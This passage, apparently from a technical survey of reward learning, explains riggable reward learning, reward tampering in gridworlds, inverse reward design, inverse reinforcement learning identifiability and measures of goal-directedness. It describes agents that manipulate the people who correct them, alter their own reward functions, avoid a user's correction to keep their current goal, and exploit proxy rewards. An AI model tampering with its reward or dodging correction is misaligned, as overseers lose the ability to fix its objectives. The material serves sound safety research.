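| Mother banking, father medicine | Asks the mother, then collects the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and collects the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

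In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it already has, because only a spoken answer can change its reward function. In the second, it avoids the question because, until it asks, it values the money at half of 10, far more than it could earn as a doctor. In the third, it asks the father only because he is nearer.

The counterfactual method has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". People who want to be able to correct an agent later may have to accept some risk that it will influence the corrections.

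### Tampering with the reward function

An agent could alter its reward function directly instead of influencing the people who supply it. The function is often a program on a computer that the agent's actions may be able to affect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares this with an experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

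Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but by mistake the initial reward function gives +1 per step for each rock in the area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds and penalise rocks. Two other squares let the agent switch the signs itself. With two rocks and one diamond, the agent can earn at most 2 per step under the original function, 1 under the corrected one, and 3 if it makes both signs positive. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will therefore tamper with the function.

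One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, R. Let S_t be the state at step t and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that step. At step k, a standard agent chooses its action to maximise the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over the remaining steps. The modified agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). It no longer gains by making both signs positive, because it would judge the resulting states by the old signs.

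The modified agent may still have a reason to prevent the user's correction. This depends on how it predicts its own later actions:

- A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) expects to act on whatever function it has later. It foresees that after a correction it would collect diamonds, which the present function penalises, so it avoids the user and continues to collect rocks.
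- A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would follow its present function for ever. It sees no reason to avoid the user, so it collects rocks until a correction happens and diamonds afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues credit Steve Omohundro with the argument that capable agents protect their goals. The TI-considering agent illustrates this argument, but the TI-ignoring agent is an exception because it pursues its present goal without considering that the goal might change. This makes it easier to correct, but it also won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage. It may also make a later objective impossible, for example by pushing the diamond into a corner where nobody can get it out. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that agents trained by Q-learning, a common learning method, may be naturally TI-ignoring, while some variants of a similar method called SARSA may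 be TI-considering.

Everitt and colleagues prove that TI-ignoring agents have no incentive to influence their reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent and the reward for a state depends only on that state. The first condition fails if other people can read the function, because an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. To ensure that TI-considering agents want only to preserve the function, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts.

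These results cover tampering with the reward function but not with the information that goes into it. An agent that covered its camera with a picture of diamonds would be tampering with that information, a problem Everitt and colleagues analyse separately.

They also consider an agent that has no fixed reward function to protect. It tries to maximise the reward its designers *intend*, and treats whatever they tell it as evidence. In the grid, this agent would go to the user as soon as possible, provided it trusted the correction. Seeking information could cause problems, for instance if the agent forced people to answer questions about their preferences. And if its assumptions about how people give evidence are wrong, it might dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

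### Treating the specified reward as evidence

A written reward function can be evidence of this kind too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so her reward function encourages speed and penalises grass. She never thinks about lava. When the robot meets lava, the function gives the lava an arbitrary score, so the robot may drive straight into it.

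Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If w̃ is the proxy, w* the true reward and M̃ the training environment, then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × the expected true reward of a robot that follows w̃ in M̃)

The number β measures how well the designer chooses proxies. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the proxy.

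Suppose the training environment has two equally long routes, one of which crosses two squares of grass. The designer had two proxy rewards to choose from, one that penalizes grass and one that rewards it, and she chose the first. The robot initially assigns equal probability to her valuing each grass square at −1 and at +1. With β at 1, a designer who disliked grass would choose the first proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. One who liked grass would choose it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. The robot's probability that she dislikes grass therefore rises from 50% to 88%.

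The robot learns nothing about lava from the proxy reward, because training contained no lava. A proxy that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in training as one that ignored it, so the designer had no reason to prefer either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to be fairly sure about what the designer tested and unsure about the rest.

Uncertainty alone may not keep the robot out of the lava. If it estimates that a lava square is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or +100, the average is 0, and it will drive through to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the bad possibilities, so the robot takes the detour. However, it may also avoid harmless new things, such as a kind of paving the designer forgot to mention.

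The exact calculation is hard because it requires working out what a robot would do under every proxy the designer could have chosen. One approximation is to work out how a robot would behave in training under the actual proxy, and treat that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times. The robot can then apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

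Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on grids where lava appeared only in the test environments, and report that it did substantially better than following the proxy literally. In some tests, the robot had no category for lava and had to work from raw sensor readings. They also tested the method on a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always identified the same squares as targets, and the proxy relied on one of them. In the test environment, some squares registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that followed the proxy literally went to those squares, while the uncertain robot chose a target that both sensors identified.

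Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the proxy is still a weighted sum of features, but the true reward can take any form for which the Bayesian calculation is practical. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines them into one estimate of the true reward. The designer can then deal with grass in one environment and lava in another without having to find a single formula that works in both.

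Uncertainty about the true reward helps only if the agent acts on that uncertainty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models the true reward as random and unknown to the agent, but its agent just maximises the proxy.

Inverse reward design lets the agent revise its *estimate* of the objective but assumes that the objective itself stays the same. This can mislead the agent if its designer changes their mind. Suppose the user in the ten-step example wrote a proxy that rewarded news before seeing any gossip, and one that rewarded gossip afterwards. An agent that assumed a single true reward would treat the two proxies as imperfect descriptions of the same preferences, and might infer that the user had always liked a bit of both.

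## Can a reward function be inferred from behaviour?

Inverse reward design starts from a written formula, but often there is only a record of what an agent did. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from that record. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first treated it formally in 2000. In the usual version, the observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and has to infer from the agent's behaviour which reward function it was maximising.

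A reward function that is 0 everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. So a reward function may fit the observed behaviour without explaining it.

How much this matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who wants a machine to copy an expert can use any inferred reward that improves the copy, even if it isn't the expert's real one. Someone who wants to know what an agent is trying to achieve, such as a biologist studying an animal, needs the real reward.

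Economists have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

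### From choices to rewards

To infer a reward function from behaviour, an observer needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Suppose an agent is in one of two places, A or B, and can stay or move at each step. Actions that lead to B earn 1, actions that lead to A earn 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. An optimal agent would go to B and stay there. It would behave the same way if staying in B earned 5, so an observer could not tell how much it valued B.

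Less consistent agents reveal more. The maximum-entropy model assumes that an agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable. With the bonus at its standard size, the agent takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′)

where the sum runs over all the available actions, and

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

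Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing to choose actions in the same way, V(s) is the value of being in state s, and E averages over the possible next states. With only two actions, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with Q as the score. In the example, Q is always 1 higher for the action that leads to B, so the agent takes that action 73% of the time.

Economists derive these formulas without assuming that people value unpredictability. In their model, people always choose what is best for them, but their choices also depend on passing influences that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models predict exactly the same behaviour if these influences follow a particular lopsided bell-shaped distribution, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

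In a large environment, the observer usually assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a road or the steepness of a hill, and looks for the weights by trial and error:

1. Guess the weights and calculate the reward for every action.
2. Solve the equations for Q and V, and work out how an agent with that reward would behave.
3. Compare how often this simulated agent and the real one meet each feature.
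4. Raise the weights of the features that the real agent meets more often, lower the others, and repeat until the two agree.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that in an environment without randomness, the final weights also maximise the probability of the observed choices. They prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their measure counts errors in the weights only to the extent that they affect behaviour. More demonstrations won't help to distinguish between sets of weights that produce the same behaviour.

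### What one environment leaves open

In the two-place example, unlimited observation gives the observer two numbers, which are how often the agent stays when it is in A and how often it stays when it is in B. The reward table has four entries, so two numbers can't determine it. The identification theorem describes exactly what remains open. Magnac and Thesmar proved it for the economists' model in 2002, and Cao and colleagues gave the machine-learning version in 2021. As Kang states it, two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same maximum-entropy policy in a given environment if and only if there is a potential Φ such that

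R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, the same change that left every ranking of policies alone when designers applied it on purpose.

To prove this, we start with two identical policies. If the policies are the same, the ratio between the probabilities of any two actions in a state is the same, so the difference between those actions' Q values is too. The two Q functions can therefore differ only by an amount that depends on the state, −Φ(s), and the V functions differ by the same amount. Since R(s, a) is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], subtracting one reward from the other gives the formula above. The same argument in reverse shows that shaping never changes the policy.

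Suppose we shape the reward in the example with a potential of 0 at A and 10 at B:

| Action | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A | 1 | 10 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Move from B | 0 | −10 |

An optimal agent goes to B and stays there under both the original and the shaped reward, and a maximum-entropy agent chooses the action that leads to B 73% of the time under both. However, the two rewards seem to describe agents with different preferences. The original seems to describe one that likes being in B, and the shaped reward one that likes arriving in B, dislikes leaving, and gets nothing from being there.

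The difference can change the agent's behaviour if something in the environment breaks. Suppose that "move" no longer works in A and leaves the agent where it is, but each action still earns the reward in the table. Under the original reward, an optimal agent in A tries to move at every step and earns 1 each time, for a total worth of 10. From B, staying forever is also worth 10, while leaving is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent stays. Under the shaped reward, trying to move from A earns 10 at every step, for a total worth of 100. Leaving B is now worth −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, and waiting one step before leaving is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72, so the agent leaves at once.

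The earlier result that potential shaping is harmless in every environment still holds if the table is recalculated when the environment changes. Of the 10 for moving from A, 9 is the discounted potential of B, which an agent that never reaches B shouldn't get. If a designer who knew the potential recalculated the table after the breakdown, that entry would fall to 1 and the agent would stay in B. An observer who has inferred the table from behaviour doesn't know how much of the 10 to remove.

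The observer could instead let the reward depend on where an action ends, giving the 10 for moving from A *and arriving in B*. But no move from A failed in the original environment, so the data don't limit the reward for a failed move. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this problem is general. If an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that average there.

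### Choosing one candidate

Economists usually pick a single reward function by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. In John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the price of a new one is known. Kang explains how to derive the rest of the reward table from the anchor rewards. In our example, suppose the observer correctly assumes that the actions leading to A earn 0.

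1. The probabilities give the differences in Q. In both places, the log of 0.731/0.269 is 1, so the action leading to B has a Q that is higher by 1.
2. Because the anchor action earns 0, the equations reduce to V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor | s). Both anchors lead to A, so V(A) = 0.9V(A) + 1.313, which gives 13.13. V(B) comes out the same.
3. Each reward is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. The anchor in A has a Q of 0.9 × 13.13, or 11.82. Moving to B therefore has a Q of 12.82, and its reward is 12.82 − 11.82 = 1.

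Suppose the observer assumes that staying put earns nothing in either place. This is wrong about B, though it sounds just as reasonable. V(A) is still 13.13, but V(B) becomes 3.13, and the same three steps give the shaped reward in the table. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but fails when the move from A breaks.

Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, whereas Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous". Both descriptions fit the example. A wrong anchor doesn't affect predictions as long as the environment stays the same, because every candidate reward function predicts the same behaviour there. But economists often infer preferences to predict how people will respond to a change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past choices alone don't show what people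 would do under a lower tax.

Another way to choose a reward function is to restrict what it can depend on. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a network to distinguish the expert's steps from an imitator's, and builds the network's score from a reward part and a potential part. This split is meant to let the reward part carry over to new environments. Kang shows that the split is reliable only if the true reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact equilibrium.

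In our example, only one reward function that depends on the state alone fits the behaviour, up to an added constant. It gives about 1.11 for each step that begins in B. After the breakdown, it correctly predicts that an optimal agent stays in B, but it exaggerates the advantage of staying. It values staying at 11.1 and leaving at 1.1, while the true values are 10 and 9. It also gives an agent in A no incentive to keep trying to move, though the true function rewards each attempt.

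### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their colleagues argue that an observer often doesn't need to choose among the candidate reward functions. Suppose the observer wants to use the reward function to calculate something else, such as an optimal policy. If reward functions that would produce the same data always give the same result in that calculation, the observer can use any of the candidates.

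The test shows which kinds of data are good enough for which purposes. Skalse and colleagues work out what remains open for several kinds, assuming an unlimited supply and a known amount of randomness in the choices:

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Choices of an agent that takes every optimal action with some probability | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of a maximum-entropy agent | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible outcomes of one action |
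| Noisy comparisons between whole runs | Shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states, and rewards for steps that cannot be reached |
| Noisy comparisons between pieces of runs, of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |

All four are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the same environment. Comparisons by a judge who never makes a mistake may not be, because they reveal only which of two runs is better. That isn't enough to decide whether to take an action that sometimes leads to a good outcome and sometimes to a bad one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a noisy judge's error rate also shows how far apart the two runs are in value, but this advantage disappears if the judge's mistakes don't follow the model's formula.

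Some uses of a reward function tolerate so much ambiguity that they require hardly any inference. The paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the agent's probability of taking each action always works as a reward function under the maximum-entropy model. This reward does not explain why the agent acts as it does. Still, if the agent follows the model, comparing two policies under this reward gives exactly the same difference in value as comparing them under the true reward, provided the environment and discount stay the same. The exact reward matters only for other purposes, such as predicting behaviour after the environment or the discount changes, or interpreting the reward values as a description of what the agent wants.

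People usually mean the last of these when they ask about an agent's objective. The two tables above work equally well for training a copy that will stay in the same environment, but they have opposite implications for whether the agent enjoys being in B.

### Watching the agent somewhere else

An observer can narrow the set of possible reward functions by watching the same agent in a changed environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an agent's behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines its reward function up to an added constant.

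We can easily check this with the broken move. In the original environment, the reward for moving from A is uncertain by 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A). When the move fails, the agent ends up in A, and the uncertainty is 0.9Φ(A) − Φ(A). A reward that fits the behaviour in both environments must satisfy both expressions with the same potential, because the other entries of the table determine Φ(A) and Φ(B) separately. This requires Φ(A) and Φ(B) to be equal, and equal potentials only add a constant to every reward.

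The observer wouldn't need many trials. After the breakdown, a maximum-entropy agent in B still stays 73% of the time under the original reward, but leaves more than 99.9% of the time under the shaped reward.

Collecting a second kind of data in the *same* environment generally helps less. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each resolves some that the other leaves, but they find that most sources leave similar ambiguities. They therefore recommend collecting data from several environments. This is easier with a computer program than with a person, because experimenters can rerun the same program in as many altered environments as they like. With people, the observer also has to assume that they want the same things in both the old and new environments.

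### When the agent's rationality is unknown

The discussion so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Nobody knows this for people or for most trained systems. A chess player who loses every game might be a bad player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models an agent as a reward function R, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

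Without further assumptions, this is hopeless. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, namely one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Suppose an agent goes to B and stays there. All of these descriptions fit:

- It plans perfectly and its reward is the original one in the table.
- It plans perfectly *badly*, always choosing the policy with the lowest return, and its reward is the original one with every sign reversed.
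- It wants nothing, and going to B and staying there is simply what it does.
- It looks only one step ahead, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever it happens to do.

A helper that picked the wrong description could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible across all policies and reward functions. Since every reward function is compatible with the behaviour, the helper can't rule that one out by observation.

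Watching the agent in more environments helped with potential shaping, but it doesn't necessarily help when the planner is also unknown. A planner that perfectly maximises R does the same thing in every environment as one that perfectly minimises −R, because minimising −R is the same as maximising R.

Scientists who face several explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this doesn't pick out the right pair:

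1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can be used to generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The agent that wants nothing and the agent that is rewarded for whatever it does can both be written down by copying out the policy and adding a few lines. They are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
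3. The perfectly bad planner costs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the planner it imitates.
4. A description that people would accept as true is probably longer, because it has to specify the agent's biases in detail.

To illustrate the last step, they cite an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of this effect for every product, along with hundreds of other biases.

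The argument has two weak points, both of which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. First, the length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the right pair could have the shortest description. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language without defining it precisely. Second, the last step is a conjecture that they support with examples. Even without that step, we couldn't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite.

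Their observer also knows only the environment and what the agent does in it, so the theorem doesn't settle what somebody could learn by inspecting the agent's workings.

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and link the need for them to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be.

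### Assumptions that are slightly wrong

Most methods assume that the agent is rational apart from random errors, as in the maximum-entropy model. This assumption excludes the perfectly bad planner, but it doesn't account for the mistakes people make that aren't random. Some researchers therefore model a particular bias and infer its strength along with the reward. Evans and colleagues did this for people who plan only a short way ahead and people who discount the near future too steeply, and Singh and colleagues did it for different attitudes to risk.

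Others try to learn the planner itself. Shah and colleagues either assumed the planner was close to noisily rational and let a flexible model adapt from there, or trained the model on cases where they already knew the reward. Skalse and Abate report that this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

Sometimes the observer knows the reward and can use behaviour to infer the agent's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers could then infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning.

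Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely correct. Observers can tolerate a small error in the model if it leads to only a small error in the inferred reward, but if it can lead to a large one, the problem may be insurmountable in practice. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions for how far an agent's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

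A modest error in an observer's assumptions can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a snack brings a person a pleasure of 5 now and a harm of 6 later, leaving them worse off by 1. The person gives later consequences only 80% of their proper weight, so the snack seems to them to be worth 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, and under the softmax formula they buy it 55% of the time. An observer who assumes that people weigh present and future equally will infer that the snack is worth +0.2 to them, and a machine that maximised this reward would serve it every time.

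More data of the same kind would make the observer more certain of the wrong answer. A good fit also doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the maximum-entropy model can fit a reward function to any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, whether or not the agent follows the model.

Experiments also show that such errors can be serious. Skalse and Abate cite work by Chan and colleagues showing that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Freedman and colleagues studied observers who are mistaken about which options a person had. For instance, an observer who doesn't realise that a shop had sold out of fruit will infer too strong a preference for the snack someone bought there. In some cases, such mistakes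 had catastrophic consequences.

A different situation can expose the bias. If the person orders a week ahead, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, and the snack seems to be worth 0.8 × (5 − 6) = −0.8. They then choose it only 31% of the time, which the unbiased model can't explain. If the observer adds the bias to the model and knows that the harm is 6, two solutions still fit both percentages. Either the pleasure is 5 and the person gives the future 80% of its weight, or the pleasure is 1.2 and they give it about 17%. The snack does more harm than good in both cases, so a machine could decide whether to serve it without determining which solution is correct.

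Even this conclusion depends on calling the 80% a bias. The same choices would fit a person who knowingly cares less about the future than about the present, and for whom the snack at the counter is worth having. Choosing between these descriptions requires a normative assumption, which observing more purchases would not provide.

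## When is it right to say that a system pursues an objective?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent is pursuing an objective, so it would return one even for a falling stone. An observer therefore needs some other reason to say that a system has an objective.

### Anything can be made to fit

Armstrong and Mindermann noted that an observer can always describe an agent as rewarded for whatever it does. For example, a mouse that always turns left perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards only turning left.

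*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a more general version of this. To interpret a system as pursuing a goal, an observer specifies an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would make success more likely in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success can never happen, all behaviour is equally good, just as every policy is optimal under a reward that is always 0.

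Requiring the system's behaviour to be the *only* optimal one would not exclude all the trivial cases. McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic system has an interpretation that meets this requirement, so even a stopped clock would count as having a goal. They also show that no system that acts partly at random meets it, which would rule out a poker player who bluffs at random.

### The intentional stance

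The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more demanding test, which is whether attributing a goal to a system helps us predict what it will do. In what he called the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with three examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which we couldn't explain by saying that the stone wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same thing. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing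 program. The network can play well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot.

This test depends partly on the observer. Somebody who could calculate the network's every move from its numbers would have little need for the intentional stance. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) summarises Dennett's view roughly this way: there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only about how well we can model it as one.

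*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a rival test based on consistency rather than predictive success. An observer checks whether a system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden parts of its environment, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot observe the full state.) The observer must know how the system works internally, whereas Dennett's test requires only its behaviour.

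### Agents and devices

Orseau and his co-authors turned the choice between the two stances into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a utility function that it tries to maximise. The observer starts with equal probabilities for the two kinds of description, calculates how likely the observed behaviour is under each, and applies Bayes' rule.

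They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models choose each move from the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. These combine into 24 situations, and with four possible moves in each, there are more than 100 trillion deterministic rules. The agent models head for one of the four balloons by the shortest route but sometimes make mistakes. The table shows the negative logarithm of the probability that each kind of model assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

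| Path | Device models | Agent models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Makes for the magenta balloon, then the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the path straight to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent models also do better on the inefficient route to the blue balloon, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path that changes direction halfway counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the agent models score 92.1 and the device models do better.

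The method limits the triviality problem by averaging over each class of models. For almost any short path, some device rule fits it, but that rule is one of trillions, so it has little influence on the average. In the general version of the theory, a utility function written to reward exactly what the system did would also have little influence, because longer descriptions get lower weights.

The result depends on which models the observer includes. We might say that the triangle following the walls wants to avoid them, but that isn't one of the four goals included. The calculation also shows only which kind of model predicts better, so it gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device's even though neither kind predicts that path well.

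Including every possible program doesn't remove this dependence. A planning routine together with a goal is also a rule that links inputs to outputs, so an agent can always be described as a device by writing out the routine. This lengthens the description by a fixed amount, and the evidence for an agent can never exceed that amount, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising programs that take a long time to run. But the penalty doesn't count the time agent models spend planning, so everything may then look like an agent, and they also have to penalise complicated goals.

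### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is optimising a particular utility function than by guessing at random.

In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a box with cheese on its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

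The hypothesis shouldn't assume that the mouse never makes mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success it could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. In a Markov decision process, these are the maximum-entropy policies that observers use in inverse reinforcement learning, with an added number β for how reliably the agent picks better actions. When β is 0, the choice is random. As β grows, the agent almost always takes the better action, and a negative β favours the worse one. The score is

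MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n))]

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π_β(action) is the probability the model gives to the action the agent took, and n is the number of available actions. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E averages over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes.

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and the score is ln 1 − ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model also gives that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and subtracting ln(1/2) gives 0.19. If the mouse moves at random, no value of β improves on chance.

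| Moves towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| 50% of the time | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

We can read these scores as evidence. For the mouse that always moves to the cheese, the best model makes that move twice as likely as random choice would, and the score of ln 2 is the logarithm of that factor. Over ten independent runs, the factor grows to 1,024. The highest possible score also grows with the number of decisions and available actions, so a less reliable agent on a long task can score higher than a more reliable one on a short task.

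In the bottom row of the table, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that an observer can distinguish the two by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

Searching over β also makes the scale of the utility function irrelevant, as it should be, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the scale arbitrary. With β fixed at 1, the model would give a perfect mouse's moves a probability of 88%. If we doubled all the utilities, that probability would rise to 98%, and the mouse would seem more goal-directed though nothing about it had changed.

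To avoid the triviality problem, the observer has to choose carefully what the utility function may depend on. A mouse that always turns left gets the cheese half the time, so it scores 0 for seeking cheese, but it scores 0.69 for a utility function that rewards turning left. If the observer can choose from a rich enough set of functions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer leave out the actions and consider only their results, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little.

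A low score is ambiguous too. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might reach the cheese only 55% of the time and score about 0.005, however hungry it was. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider this a general weakness of behavioural tests. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids to a goal square, and it chose the best move less often as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which leaves it equally difficult, made no significant difference.

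They also found that some departures from the best route were not random. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still nearly always reached the goal, but it picked up the key on 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. An observer who tested only the hypothesis that the model pursues the goal would have counted these moves as mistakes.

### When the candidate is unknown

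Often the observer doesn't have a particular utility function in mind. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every function in some class and take the highest. If the mouse's utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, there are just three functions to consider: one where it prefers having the cheese, one where it prefers not having it, and one where it doesn't care. All others differ from these only in scale or by an added constant.

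For larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function and is adjusted, together with β, to predict the agent's behaviour as well as possible. The search may miss the best function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. The calculation also requires the observer to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of the agent's behaviour isn't enough.

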